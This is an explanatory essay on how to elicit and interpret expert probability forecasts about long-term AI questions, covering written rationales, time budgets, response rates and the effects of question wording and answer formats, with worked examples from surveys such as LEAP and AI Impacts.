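# Eliciting expert probabilities on long-term AI questions when there is little time for written reasons

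## What an expert forecast contains and what the written reasons are for

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from people who know a subject well, when the data that would settle the question do not yet exist. Safety engineers have long used it for rare accidents, and volcanologists for eruptions. Researchers and officials now use it for artificial intelligence (AI), to ask when machines will match human abilities, how much work machines will take over, or how likely a catastrophe is, often decades ahead. The experts are busy, and a panel (here, roughly five to thirty people answering the same questions) often gives numbers with very little explanation.

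One such panel met on 21 January 2023. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a strong record on current events, published eight members' probabilities of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what an able person can. They ranged from 20% to 40% for AGI by 2030, from 44% to 75% by 2050, and from 67% to 93% by 2100. Two of the eight forecasts have a one-line footnote about the forecaster's view. The group also made some remarks on why its collective estimate had changed since the last time, and its members had earlier spent several weekly meetings going through a long report on AI risk, so they clearly had reasons. But a reader cannot find out why the forecaster labelled F9 gave 44% for 2050 when F1 gave 75%.

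Whether AGI will arrive by 2050 is a long-horizon question, meaning that nobody will know the answer for years or decades, if ever. Forecasters call settling a question its resolution, and they try to set the criteria in advance. Samotsvety's criterion was a hard version of the Turing test. The judges do their best to identify the machine, which competes against a person who has better general knowledge than 95% of the population and can consult experts.

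The answer to such a question can be a probability, as here, or a set of quantile forecasts. A quantile forecast is a value that the forecaster thinks the outcome will fall below with a stated probability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of several hundred AI experts that typically asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert in that survey gave 2039, 2050 and 2065 as those three points for the arrival of AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100.

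Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them occur. The same survey includes a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency.

A rationale is a forecaster's written explanation of a forecast, and it can be short. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks contributors for a brief account of what significantly affected their forecast, with links to any useful sources (*Frequently Asked Questions*, 2024).

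### Facts, reasons and models

A rationale can contain three kinds of material. To see how they differ, suppose a panel is asked whether, by the end of 2040, software will read most routine chest X-rays in British hospitals with no doctor checking the result. One panellist answers 36%.

The expert might support her forecast with a fact: "Four hospitals already let software sign off the scans it finds normal." She might give a reason: "Hospitals cannot hire enough radiologists, so they will press the regulator for permission." Or she might write down a model: "I put 90% on the software becoming accurate enough, 80% on the regulator then letting it work alone, and 50% on most hospitals adopting it by 2040 if the regulator does. That makes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36."

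A sceptical reader can check the fact by calling the hospitals. The reason is open to argument, and it doesn't include the size of the effect. A shortage of radiologists raises the probability, but the reader can't tell whether it does so by two points or thirty. With the model, a reader can change one input and recalculate the forecast. Someone who thinks hospitals will buy quickly can replace the 50% with 80% and get about 58%. The model may still be wrong, because its three inputs are guesses, and multiplying them gives a wrong answer if the expert has left out another route to the same outcome.

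Samotsvety mentions a real model of this kind in its remarks. The group reports that some members still gave substantial weight to sceptical estimates from sources such as Laplace's law, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* years without the event, the rule gives a probability of *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1) that it happens within the next *k* years. If the count starts in 1956, when AI research got its name, there were 67 years without AGI up to the end of 2022, and the rule gives 8/76, or about 10.5%, for the eight years to the end of 2030. Starting the count in 2012, when the current wave of deep learning took off, raises the probability to 8/20, or 40%.

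All eight answers for 2030 lie between those two results, but the members may well have disagreed about something other than the starting year. The group says it had come to rely more on direct considerations, such as year-by-year progress and the chance of a war over Taiwan. Still, if a panellist had written "Laplace from 1956, then doubled because of recent progress", those ten or so words would have given readers reasoning they could dispute.

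### What people use the reasons for

The most basic use of written reasons is to find out how each forecaster interpreted the question. Samotsvety told its members to read the definition of AGI "in spirit", to avoid annoying edge cases. This is sensible, but it leaves each member to decide what the spirit covers. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about how much of the school week American pupils would spend with AI teaching tools, because forecasters had read it in opposing ways. A sentence from each forecaster could reveal such a difference, which would be hard to see from the percentages alone.

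The danger is greater with AGI because the term has several common meanings. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability first exists, while economists tend to forecast when it changes the economy. An expert who expects AGI by 2030 and another who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Sarma and colleagues also find that plenty of disagreement remains when people share a definition and look at the same data, so clarifying the question resolves only some of it.

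Panellists also learn from each other's reasons. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* interviews two analysts who did well in one of its tournaments. Chris Adams recalls that he misread the definition of a metric in a question about the US Space Force's budget and had to correct course after reading other people's rationales. Joseph Matveyenko had been using recent months or seasonal averages as a starting frequency until other forecasters pointed out that this was not a true base rate. These are only two anecdotes, both about short-range questions with data to check, but it is hard to see how numbers alone could have prompted either correction. A panellist who sees only that the others' forecasts are twenty points lower learns that somebody is mistaken, but can't tell who it is or what they got wrong.

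Written reasons also help an outside reader, such as an official, decide how much weight to put on the number. In the Samotsvety panel, F1's probability of AGI reached 50% in 2034 and F4's in 2039, yet for 2100 F1 gave 78% and F4 gave 93%. The footnote to F1's row explains the lower figure by saying that an irrecoverable catastrophe might come first. Without that footnote, an official could conclude that F1 doubted AGI was possible at all, and be reassured by the missing 22 points when they reflect the risk of catastrophe.

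Some rationales are less helpful. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) analysed 1,862 rationales from panels of human experts and panels of language models that had estimated the same risks. The rationales showed the mechanism behind one sharp disagreement between the panels, over the impact of ransoms, but not behind another, on tasks that asked for counts. The researchers also had a language model label each rationale for eleven patterns. Panel and task together accounted for 27.1% of the variation in how far panellists raised their estimates above the baseline, and adding the labels increased this to 28.9%.

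So knowing which kinds of argument a person used may reveal very little about their forecast. This conclusion is tentative, because a label records that an argument is present but not how much weight the person gave it. Most short written rationales also leave out that weight, though.

Finally, written reasons can help people work out, years later, why a forecast went wrong. Epoch AI, the research organisation that had asked Samotsvety for its update, lists another set of probabilities for the same three years: 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, the last of which matches F1's. They come from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report "Biological Anchors". Cotra published the whole calculation, which estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system and then when developers would be able to afford that much.

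Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) revisits Cotra's model with newer data. Cotra had been close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper. The large error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods cut the computation needed for a given result. Cotra estimated about 30% a year, and the later figure is about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, the model assumed effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. When another analyst put the newer numbers into a later model based on Cotra's, the forecast date for AGI moved to 2030.

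Alexander could even see how the error came about. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers, and had written that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

One of the inputs to Cotra's forecast has failed, though strictly speaking the forecast itself has not failed yet. Alexander regards a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible, but the median expert in the spring 2026 survey still said 2050, under a somewhat different definition. A written model has parts that people can check decades before the question resolves, which will never be possible for F9's 44%.

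### Why a distant date makes the reasons matter more

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a year has a record of several hundred such forecasts. People who use the forecasts can judge the forecaster by that record and do not need to know how the forecaster thinks.

Sarma and colleagues note that no forecast of AGI's arrival has resolved, and that the field lacks the competing research groups and the decades of correction that weather forecasting has had. Waiting for one to resolve will not help much either. If AGI has arrived by 2050, that will favour F1's 75% over F9's 44%, but only slightly, since one event is compatible with both people being well calibrated. *Improving judgments of existential risk* adds that rigorous resolution of the most policy-relevant questions may take decades, by which time it may be too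 late to act on the answer.

This leaves a reader with only the reasoning and the author's record on other questions to go on. The record is a weaker guide than it looks. Samotsvety warns that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within twelve months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that skill at forecasting near-term current events may not carry over to distant and radically new ones. It also notes that Samotsvety's members are a selected group, with more interest in AI than other superforecasters.

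A good general forecasting record may not carry over to AI, even at short range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines 38 questions from a 2022 tournament that have since resolved. Participants had underestimated AI progress, as measured by tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more than the others. This does not show that the superforecasters are wrong about 2050, but it suggests that an official should not accept an unexplained number about AI merely because the forecaster has done well at predicting elections.

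Domain knowledge is not a reliable substitute. Sarma and colleagues cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed.

### No reasons, private reasons, published reasons

When a forecast appears without its reasons, any of several things may have happened, and they differ in what people can still recover.

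If the organisers never collected written reasons, even they cannot tell a bold forecast from a misread question. If they ask the panellists two years later, the panellists will have to reconstruct their reasons.

Organisers may also collect reasons but keep them private. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lets its forecasters read one another's rationales and includes rationales in frequent reports to government. Readers can then spot misreadings, panellists can learn from each other, and officials can judge how much weight to give the probabilities. Outsiders who see only the combined probability can't do any of this. But privacy may have an advantage, since an employee of an AI company might write more frankly for twenty other panellists than for the public.

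Finally, the organisers may publish the reasons, as Cotra did with a model many pages long. People disagree about whether a forecast is worth publishing without them. Samotsvety's forecast is hard to classify because its members had discussed their views with each other, but the public got a summary of the group's thinking and almost nothing from individuals.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took another approach to partial publication by publishing excerpts. It is a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The 272 experts could add written comments to their ratings of 24 risks. For each risk, the researchers published three to five excerpts, chosen to be representative, distinct, concrete and clear, and removed anything that linked an excerpt to an individual. Readers can therefore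 see which arguments the experts made, but cannot connect an argument to a rating. Selecting for clarity also filters out muddled comments, which are the most likely to reveal that an expert misread the question.

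## How much time experts give and how much they write

Experts can write out their reasons only in the time left after they read the question and settle on a number. Few projects have measured that time. The best figures come from Murphy and colleagues' monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its November 2025 report covers the first three surveys.

A LEAP survey has five or six forecasting questions, and the organisers tell panellists to expect it to take 30 to 40 minutes. The median expert spent 44 minutes, the median superforecaster 90, and the median member of the public 29. The median expert therefore spent about eight minutes on each question, which included reading the background and resolution criteria, choosing a probability or a set of quantiles, often for several different years, and writing a rationale.

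The true figure is probably higher, because the software stops timing when a panellist leaves the survey page. It doesn't count, for example, twenty minutes spent reading about data-centre construction in another tab.

The 339 experts who completed at least one of these surveys wrote rationales averaging 92 words, or about five sentences. Only a quarter of the rationales ran past 100 words and 8% past 200, so a few long ones must have raised the average, and the typical one was probably closer to 60 or 70 words. Superforecasters wrote longer rationales, with 47% running past 100 words and 23% past 200.

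Pay doesn't explain the difference between experts and superforecasters. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a year of twelve surveys, or about $167 a survey, and pays superforecasters half that. Based on the time the survey recorded, the median expert earned roughly $227 an hour and the median superforecaster $56. Most superforecasters qualified through forecasting tournaments, which presumably attract people who enjoy this kind of work. An organiser who wants longer reasons might do better to invite different people than to raise the fee.

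LEAP also awards prizes for the best rationales in each survey. People and language models score them together, and the organisers keep the criteria secret so that nobody can tailor a rationale to them. Paid experts nearly always write something, though usually only a short paragraph. Murphy and colleagues excluded anyone who averaged both under 15 minutes per survey and under ten words per rationale, and this removed only two experts. They required both conditions because some experts finish quickly by declining questions on which they have inside information.

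### Sixteen minutes and eighty hours

Other projects have asked experts for far less time than LEAP, or far more. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and each could claim $50 for taking part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the survey took a median of 16 minutes.

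The organisers gave each person a random selection of the questions, so the survey could include many more than anyone could answer in 16 minutes. One part listed 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and asked when AI would be able to do them. Each researcher saw four of the 39, and each task still received around 250 estimates. The organisers asked more people the questions they cared about most, so 1,714 answered the one about machines outperforming humans at every task and 774 answered the one about every occupation.

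Nearly all the answers were probabilities, years or multiple-choice ratings, so the survey is good evidence of how widely AI researchers' opinions vary but gives little evidence of their reasons. For example, Grace and colleagues could only guess why respondents expected machines to master every task about 70 years before they mastered every occupation.

Adversarial collaborations are at the opposite extreme. In these projects, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven were worried that it would. Each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours on it over eight weeks. The median was 80 hours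 for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group.

Forecasting took up less than a third of those hours. Participants made 33 quick forecasts, at a recommended ten minutes each, and four in-depth ones of about an hour each, for a total of nine and a half hours. A one-hour call every two weeks with someone from the other side added four more. That leaves more than half of the worried group's 31 hours for reading and arguing on the project's forum. The sceptics also had assigned reading and three hours of questions with AI risk specialists, but they must still have spent some sixty hours on reading and written discussion.

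This effort produced about 250 suggested cruxes, meaning sub-questions whose answers would substantially change someone's probability. It also left each side able to summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides hardly moved closer to agreement. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%, and several people attributed their change to events in the news. A study that uses this much expert time will probably explain why the experts disagree, but it may well not bring them to a consensus.

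Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for an amount of time in between. Their survey of economists and AI specialists took eight hours on average, and they paid the experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours. The experts reported their own hours, so any error in the pay records is probably in the opposite direction from LEAP's.

### Ten experts, one hour each

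Most small panels have far less than eight hours per expert. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of typical size, with eight experts and ten superforecasters (METR 2025). An official who has ten experts for one hour each could ask twelve questions with no written reasons, six with a paragraph of reasons each, or two with a full page each.

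The table assumes that reading a question and its background takes two minutes and that people draft at 20 words a minute. It counts a paragraph as 92 words, the LEAP average, and a page as 400 words. People give one number for each question.

| | Twelve questions, no reasons | Six questions, a paragraph each | Two questions, a page each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per question | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Of which reading | 2 | 2 | 2 |
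| Of which writing | 0 | about 5 | 20 |
| Left for working out the number | 3 | about 3 | 8 |
| Numbers from the whole panel | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| Words from the whole panel | 0 | about 5,500 | 8,000 |

Asking for a paragraph raises the time per question from five minutes to ten, which halves the number of questions an expert can answer. The writing takes up the extra five minutes, so the expert has no more time to work out the probability. This division is rough, because people also think while they write. But an organiser shouldn't assume that an expert with ten minutes per question considers each one for twice as long as an expert with five.

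The six-question plan is realistic, since it is close to what LEAP's experts already do in 44 minutes plus whatever time they spend away from the page. The two-question plan is optimistic because Rosenberg and colleagues allowed about an hour for an in-depth forecast, and few LEAP experts write even half a page when they choose the length. Some of the ten experts would probably submit only 150 words.

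The official also learns different things. In the earlier example of software that reads chest X-rays with no doctor checking the result, the organisers can use twelve questions to ask separately about accuracy, regulatory permission and adoption by hospitals, each for several dates. They can then check whether an expert's answers are consistent. But consistent answers can still rest on a misreading, for instance if an expert thought "no doctor checking" allowed weekly spot checks.

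A paragraph of explanation will often reveal that an expert has misread the question, and ten paragraphs on the same question also show whether experts who agree on 40% have the same reason. This amount of writing is manageable to read, since one official can read 5,500 words in under half an hour. LEAP's experts wrote more than 460,000 words in three surveys, which would take one reader most of a working week.

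In a page, an expert can describe a model and its inputs and say what would change their mind. The drawback is that a panel with only two questions would lose half its results if the experts misread one. When LEAP's forecasters misread the question about AI in schools, Murphy and colleagues could drop it and still had the rest of the survey.

The six paragraphs look like the best use of the hour for an official who needs a handful of quantities. The full pages make sense when a decision depends on one number. A mixture of six questions without reasons and three with a paragraph may be better than either. It also fills an hour, and it produces 90 numbers and 30 paragraphs. The organisers should save the paragraphs for the questions that people are most likely to interpret differently.

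### Getting more out of the hour

Cutting questions is the simplest way to leave experts time for written reasons, but it narrows what the panel covers. When a reader criticised a question that offered only three scenarios for AI progress, Connacher Murphy, LEAP's lead author, replied that more scenarios would have described the possibilities more completely, but would also have made the survey more burdensome and, Murphy expected, the answers worse.

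Random assignment worked well for AI Impacts but is much less useful for a small panel. If ten experts each took four of the 39 tasks, most tasks would get a single answer. If each expert instead answered six of twelve questions, each question would get five answers, and the average of five people's answers is about 40% noisier than the average of ten. Splitting the questions also makes it harder to tell whether two questions got different answers because the questions differ or because different people answered them. A reasonable compromise is for everyone to answer the two or three most important questions and for the organisers to divide the rest among them.

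Organisers can also make comments optional, which takes no extra work and spares experts who have nothing to add. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey could skip all but one of the questions, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, excluding questions that asked for free text. Because of that exclusion, the figure doesn't show that busy people will write comments when they don't have to. Optional comments may also fail to reveal misunderstandings, because an expert who has misread a question doesn't know there is anything to explain.

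Paying experts gets more of them to take part. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) began with two random groups of 1,003 researchers, offering $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The response from the paid group was so much better that the organisers then offered $50 to everyone, including the people they had first asked to take part for free.

It is less clear whether money makes people write more or better. Karger and colleagues promised ten prizes of $500 for the experts' best rationales. That averages about $34 for each of the 147 experts who finished, compared with a fee of at least $500. Neither they nor Murphy and colleagues report a comparison with experts who weren't offered prizes.

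Staff can do some of the experts' work for them. LEAP's organisers supply background and past data for each question, which saves each expert twenty minutes of searching. Panellists can also drag points on a chart instead of typing numbers. Karger and colleagues checked the answers for contradictions afterwards and wrote to the people concerned so that they could correct their forecasts.

Showing experts a current figure can also give them all the same mistake. For a question about the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI, LEAP showed its panellists a current figure of 2%. The researchers behind that figure later revised their paper, and Murphy and colleagues now put the starting point at 4.1%. Anyone who reasoned "about nine times today's level by 2030" and answered 18% had started from about half the revised figure. If experts write even one sentence about how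 they used the baseline, staff can find such forecasts later and ask for a correction.

### Who agrees to take part, and who stays

Longer surveys tend to have lower response rates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 21% response rate for a 12-minute survey of AI researchers in 2016, which the organisers kept short partly so that people with strong views would not dominate. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports 17%, including partial responses, for a 2019 survey that took a median of 17.4 minutes. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a 15% response rate. LEAP, which asks experts for 44 minutes every month, received completed surveys from about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on its recruitment lists. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts for an eight-hour survey, and 3% finished it.

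The trend is suggestive, but these surveys differed in many ways besides length. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that only 6.2% of the AI researchers who received its invitation in May 2024 took part, a lower rate than LEAP's for a single survey. How organisers approach people seems to matter a great deal. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), researchers asked attendees at three AI conferences in person to take part, and emailed a link to those who agreed. Half of the people who gave an address responded, and 40% completed everything. These rates exclude anyone who refused on the spot, so they aren't comparable with those of the email surveys. Still, small panels usually recruit by personal invitation, and their organisers can hope for a response rate well above 3%.

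The more serious worry is that the people who decline differ from those who accept. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to answer the AI Impacts survey as the average person contacted, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also found that respondents to the 2019 survey were more often academics and had less citation impact than non-respondents.

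In LEAP, the shortfall in responses was largest among employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, who made up 18% of the people invited and 8% of those who responded. They are the people most likely to know what unreleased models can do. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good and includes many people working on AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents.

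Very few of the most eminent experts take part when a survey requires eight hours of work. Well-known economists, a group that included Nobel laureates, made up 11% of the economists whom Karger and colleagues set out to sample, but only two of the 69 in the final sample. The share of economists with more than 10,000 citations fell from 26% to 10%. Those who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European. In contrast, 38 of the 54 superforecasters whom the researchers invited finished the same survey, at a lower rate of pay.

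It is hard to say how far this distorts the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented groups and saw no meaningful change in their results. In the AI Impacts survey, senior researchers were about as likely as everyone else to give at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Karger and colleagues found that reweighting barely changed most of their headline results but made a moderate to large difference to the economists' long-range forecasts of how many people will be in the labour force.

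Reweighting also can't supply the views of a group with no members on the panel. If a panel of ten includes one employee of a leading AI company, doubling that person's weight doubles the influence of their individual quirks. A small panel may do better to ask such employees for fifteen minutes and three numbers than to insist on an hour and lose them. It would lack reasons from the people whose reasons an official would most like to read, but it would still have their forecasts.

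Panels surveyed repeatedly also lose members, mostly at the start. The number of experts completing LEAP surveys fell 23% from the first survey to the second and 4% from the second to the third. The second drop ranged from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy specialists. By spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could compare answers to the first and eighth surveys for 264 experts and superforecasters, about two-thirds of those who had completed any of the first three.

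A panel of ten that lost members at LEAP's initial rate would be down to seven or eight by its second session. Organisers can therefore invite a dozen people and put the most important questions first. They can also choose people with a record of staying involved. The RAND Forecasting Initiative pays "Pro Forecasters" a monthly rate for ten hours of forecasting, and recruits them from users of its site who have been accurate and active over the past year. Few professors or AI company engineers are likely to have spent a year forecasting on the site to qualify.

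## Asking for the number: wording and answer formats

When experts give numbers without written reasons, the organisers have to prevent misreadings through the wording of the question and the answer format. These choices also shift the answers of people who understood the question, sometimes by more than the experts disagree with each other.

### Four ways to ask about the same thing

An organiser has at least four ways to ask a panellist the earlier question about hospital software that reads chest X-rays. One person could give all the answers in this table without changing their beliefs.

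| Format | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-date | What is the probability that, by the end of 2040, software will read most routine chest X-rays alone? | 36% |
| Fixed-probability | By the end of which year does that probability reach 10%, 50% and 90%? | 2032, 2045, 2075 |
| Three quantiles | What share of routine chest X-rays will software read alone in 2040? Give the values that the share has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. | 10%, 35%, 65% |
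| Four-step interval | For the same share, what is the lowest plausible value, the highest, and your best guess? How confident are you that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest? | 10%, 65%, 35%; 50% confident |

A fixed-date question is the quickest to answer. But an answer for a single date doesn't show whether the expert expects the change soon after it or never, so organisers usually ask about several dates. The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* asked researchers for the probability that human-level machine intelligence would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years.

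The fixed-probability version instead asks for the year by which the probability reaches a given level, so its answers are quantile forecasts of a date. It works poorly for events that may never happen. An expert who puts 15% on "never" thinks the probability will never reach 90%, so she cannot honestly give a year for that level. This position is common. The AI researchers in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* gave, on average, a 29% probability that AI systems will never have subjective experience, but the fixed-probability version of the survey did not let anyone answer "never", a problem that a tick-box would have solved.

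Quantiles suit quantities such as shares, costs and hours. The usual alternative is to divide the range into bins and have the forecaster spread 100% across them. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods with 1,147 people recruited online. For questions like the price of a dollar in roubles at the end of May 2024, people gave either five quantiles or a probability for each of five bins, such as 85 to 90 roubles. The correlation between people's forecasting performance in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with bins. Quantiles were therefore better at identifying skilled forecasters, though this doesn't show that they make forecasts more accurate.

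Quantiles also confused some participants, who typed their five values in reverse order or in a pattern that rose and then fell like a bell curve. The full paper, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, reports more frequent errors and signs of difficulty with quantiles than with bins. AI researchers would presumably cope better than the general public, but a panel whose members have never given a quantile probably needs a practice question.

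In the four-step interval, the expert chooses a range that feels natural and then says how confident she is in it. Organisers ask for the lowest and highest values before the best guess, so that the guess doesn't narrow the range. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) similarly collect a best guess and a confidence interval for each parameter in their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They follow the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate privately, discuss, and estimate again.

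### Putting intervals on one scale

When experts choose their own confidence levels, their intervals can't be compared directly. Suppose two panellists answer the question about the share of X-rays. The first is 50% confident that the share is between 20% and 50%, with a best guess of 35%. The second is 90% confident that it is between 10% and 65%, with a best guess of 30%. The second panellist appears much less sure because the second range is almost twice as wide.

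A common remedy is to stretch or shrink each side of the interval in proportion to the confidence:

new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

With a target of 80%, the multiplier for the first panellist is 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6. Both ends of the range are 15 points from the best guess, and 15 × 1.6 = 24, so the new range is 11% to 59%. The second panellist's multiplier is 80 ÷ 90, or about 0.89. The lower end moves from 20 points below the best guess to about 18, and the upper end moves from 35 points above it to about 31. The new range is 12% to 61%, so the two panellists are about equally uncertain.

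The rule is crude because it assumes that an interval's width is proportional to its confidence level. On a bell curve, an 80% interval is 1.9 times as wide as a 50% interval and 0.78 times as wide as a 90% one. With those multipliers, the first panellist's range becomes 6% to 64% and the second's 14% to 57%, so the first is now the less certain. The rule can also give impossible values. If the first panellist had put the lowest share at 10%, the rescaled figure would have been −5%, which the organisers would have had to cut off at zero. The errors are smallest when the target is close to the confidence levels that most panellists gave. Organisers can avoid the problem by asking everyone for an 80% interval, but panellists then can't choose their own confidence level, which is the format's main attraction.

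### How far the format moves the answer

AI Impacts asks all its timing questions in both the fixed-date and the fixed-probability form, and assigns each respondent to one form at random. Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. In 2023, for the question about machines outperforming humans at every task, the average curve reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probability group and after 34 years in the fixed-date group. The published combined estimate, 2047, falls between the two groups' dates of about 2040 and 2057.

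Grace and colleagues had found a gap in the same direction in their earlier surveys. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The 17-year gap is larger than the survey's most noticed change, a 13-year move toward earlier dates in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. An official who compared a fixed-date panel from one year with a fixed-probability panel from the next could easily mistake the effect of the format for a shift in expert opinion.

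The gap doesn't always appear. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* also used both forms, and after fitting curves the researchers found no significant difference between them (p = 0.88). The raw answers did differ for 2100. In the fixed-date form, the median AI researcher gave a 70% probability by that year, but when the other form asked for the year when the probability would reach 90%, the median answer was also 2100. The missing "never" option could explain that difference. Because the gap varies, organisers can't correct for the format by adding a standard number of years.

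How the event is worded can matter even more. AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation seems to be a set of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first. The 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in the 2016 survey they were 45 and 122 years away.

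Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the different answers to the tasks and occupations questions. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that machines would master late, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may have thought of physical work for only one of the questions. Others may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility. The two questions may also not be equivalent. Murphy, who was defending LEAP's own questions at the time, thought that people could reasonably disagree about this.

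If respondents were thinking about adoption, their 2116 estimate is hardly a forecast of AI capabilities. A sentence of explanation from each of a few dozen respondents might have shown which explanation is right.

The largest known effect of wording and answer format comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the public, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

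The follow-up used the "1 in X" format and also showed examples, so either could be responsible. People mostly see "1 in X" used for lotteries and freak accidents, and percentages used for elections and the weather. But the examples may also have acted as anchors, pulling answers towards their figures whether or not those were relevant. Showing the same examples as percentages would help to separate the two effects.

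An institute employee, in a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, because most of the experts already had considered views. That is plausible, but even a far smaller effect would matter. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI, and its superforecasters gave 0.38%. If the format could shift experts' answers by a factor of ten, that shift would be larger than the roughly eightfold gap between the two groups.

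Background notes can act as anchors too. The tournament's notes on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant suspected that many others had treated 10% as the pessimists' figure and hadn't wanted to go above it. For very small risks, a simple precaution is to have the software convert percentages to odds as people type, so that anyone who enters 0.1% also sees "1 in 1,000".

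### A share of votes reported as a probability

In its first survey, LEAP described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI is a useful assistant, but people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI can write a Pulitzer-worthy novel and do years of research in days, weeks or months. LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the progress made. Experts' answers for "rapid" averaged 23%.

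Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world most like the rapid scenario. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), also presented the figure as a chance. A footnote in the report described the question differently, as the probability that panellists would choose "rapid". A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the problem, and the pseudonymous writer titotal then explained it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

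This example is adapted from one by titotal. A panellist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel is decent but fallible, so she gives "rapid" a 90% chance of being the most common vote if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. She expects 86% of panellists to vote "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second.

| Reading of the question | Calculation | Answer |
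|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | her own belief | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% | 35% |

The second and third answers happen to be close, but the 36% is a probability, while the 35% is a weighted average of two possible outcomes, 86% and 20%. Though she doesn't expect a vote of 35% in either case, it is her best answer because LEAP's scoring penalises the square of the error. If the scoring penalised the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

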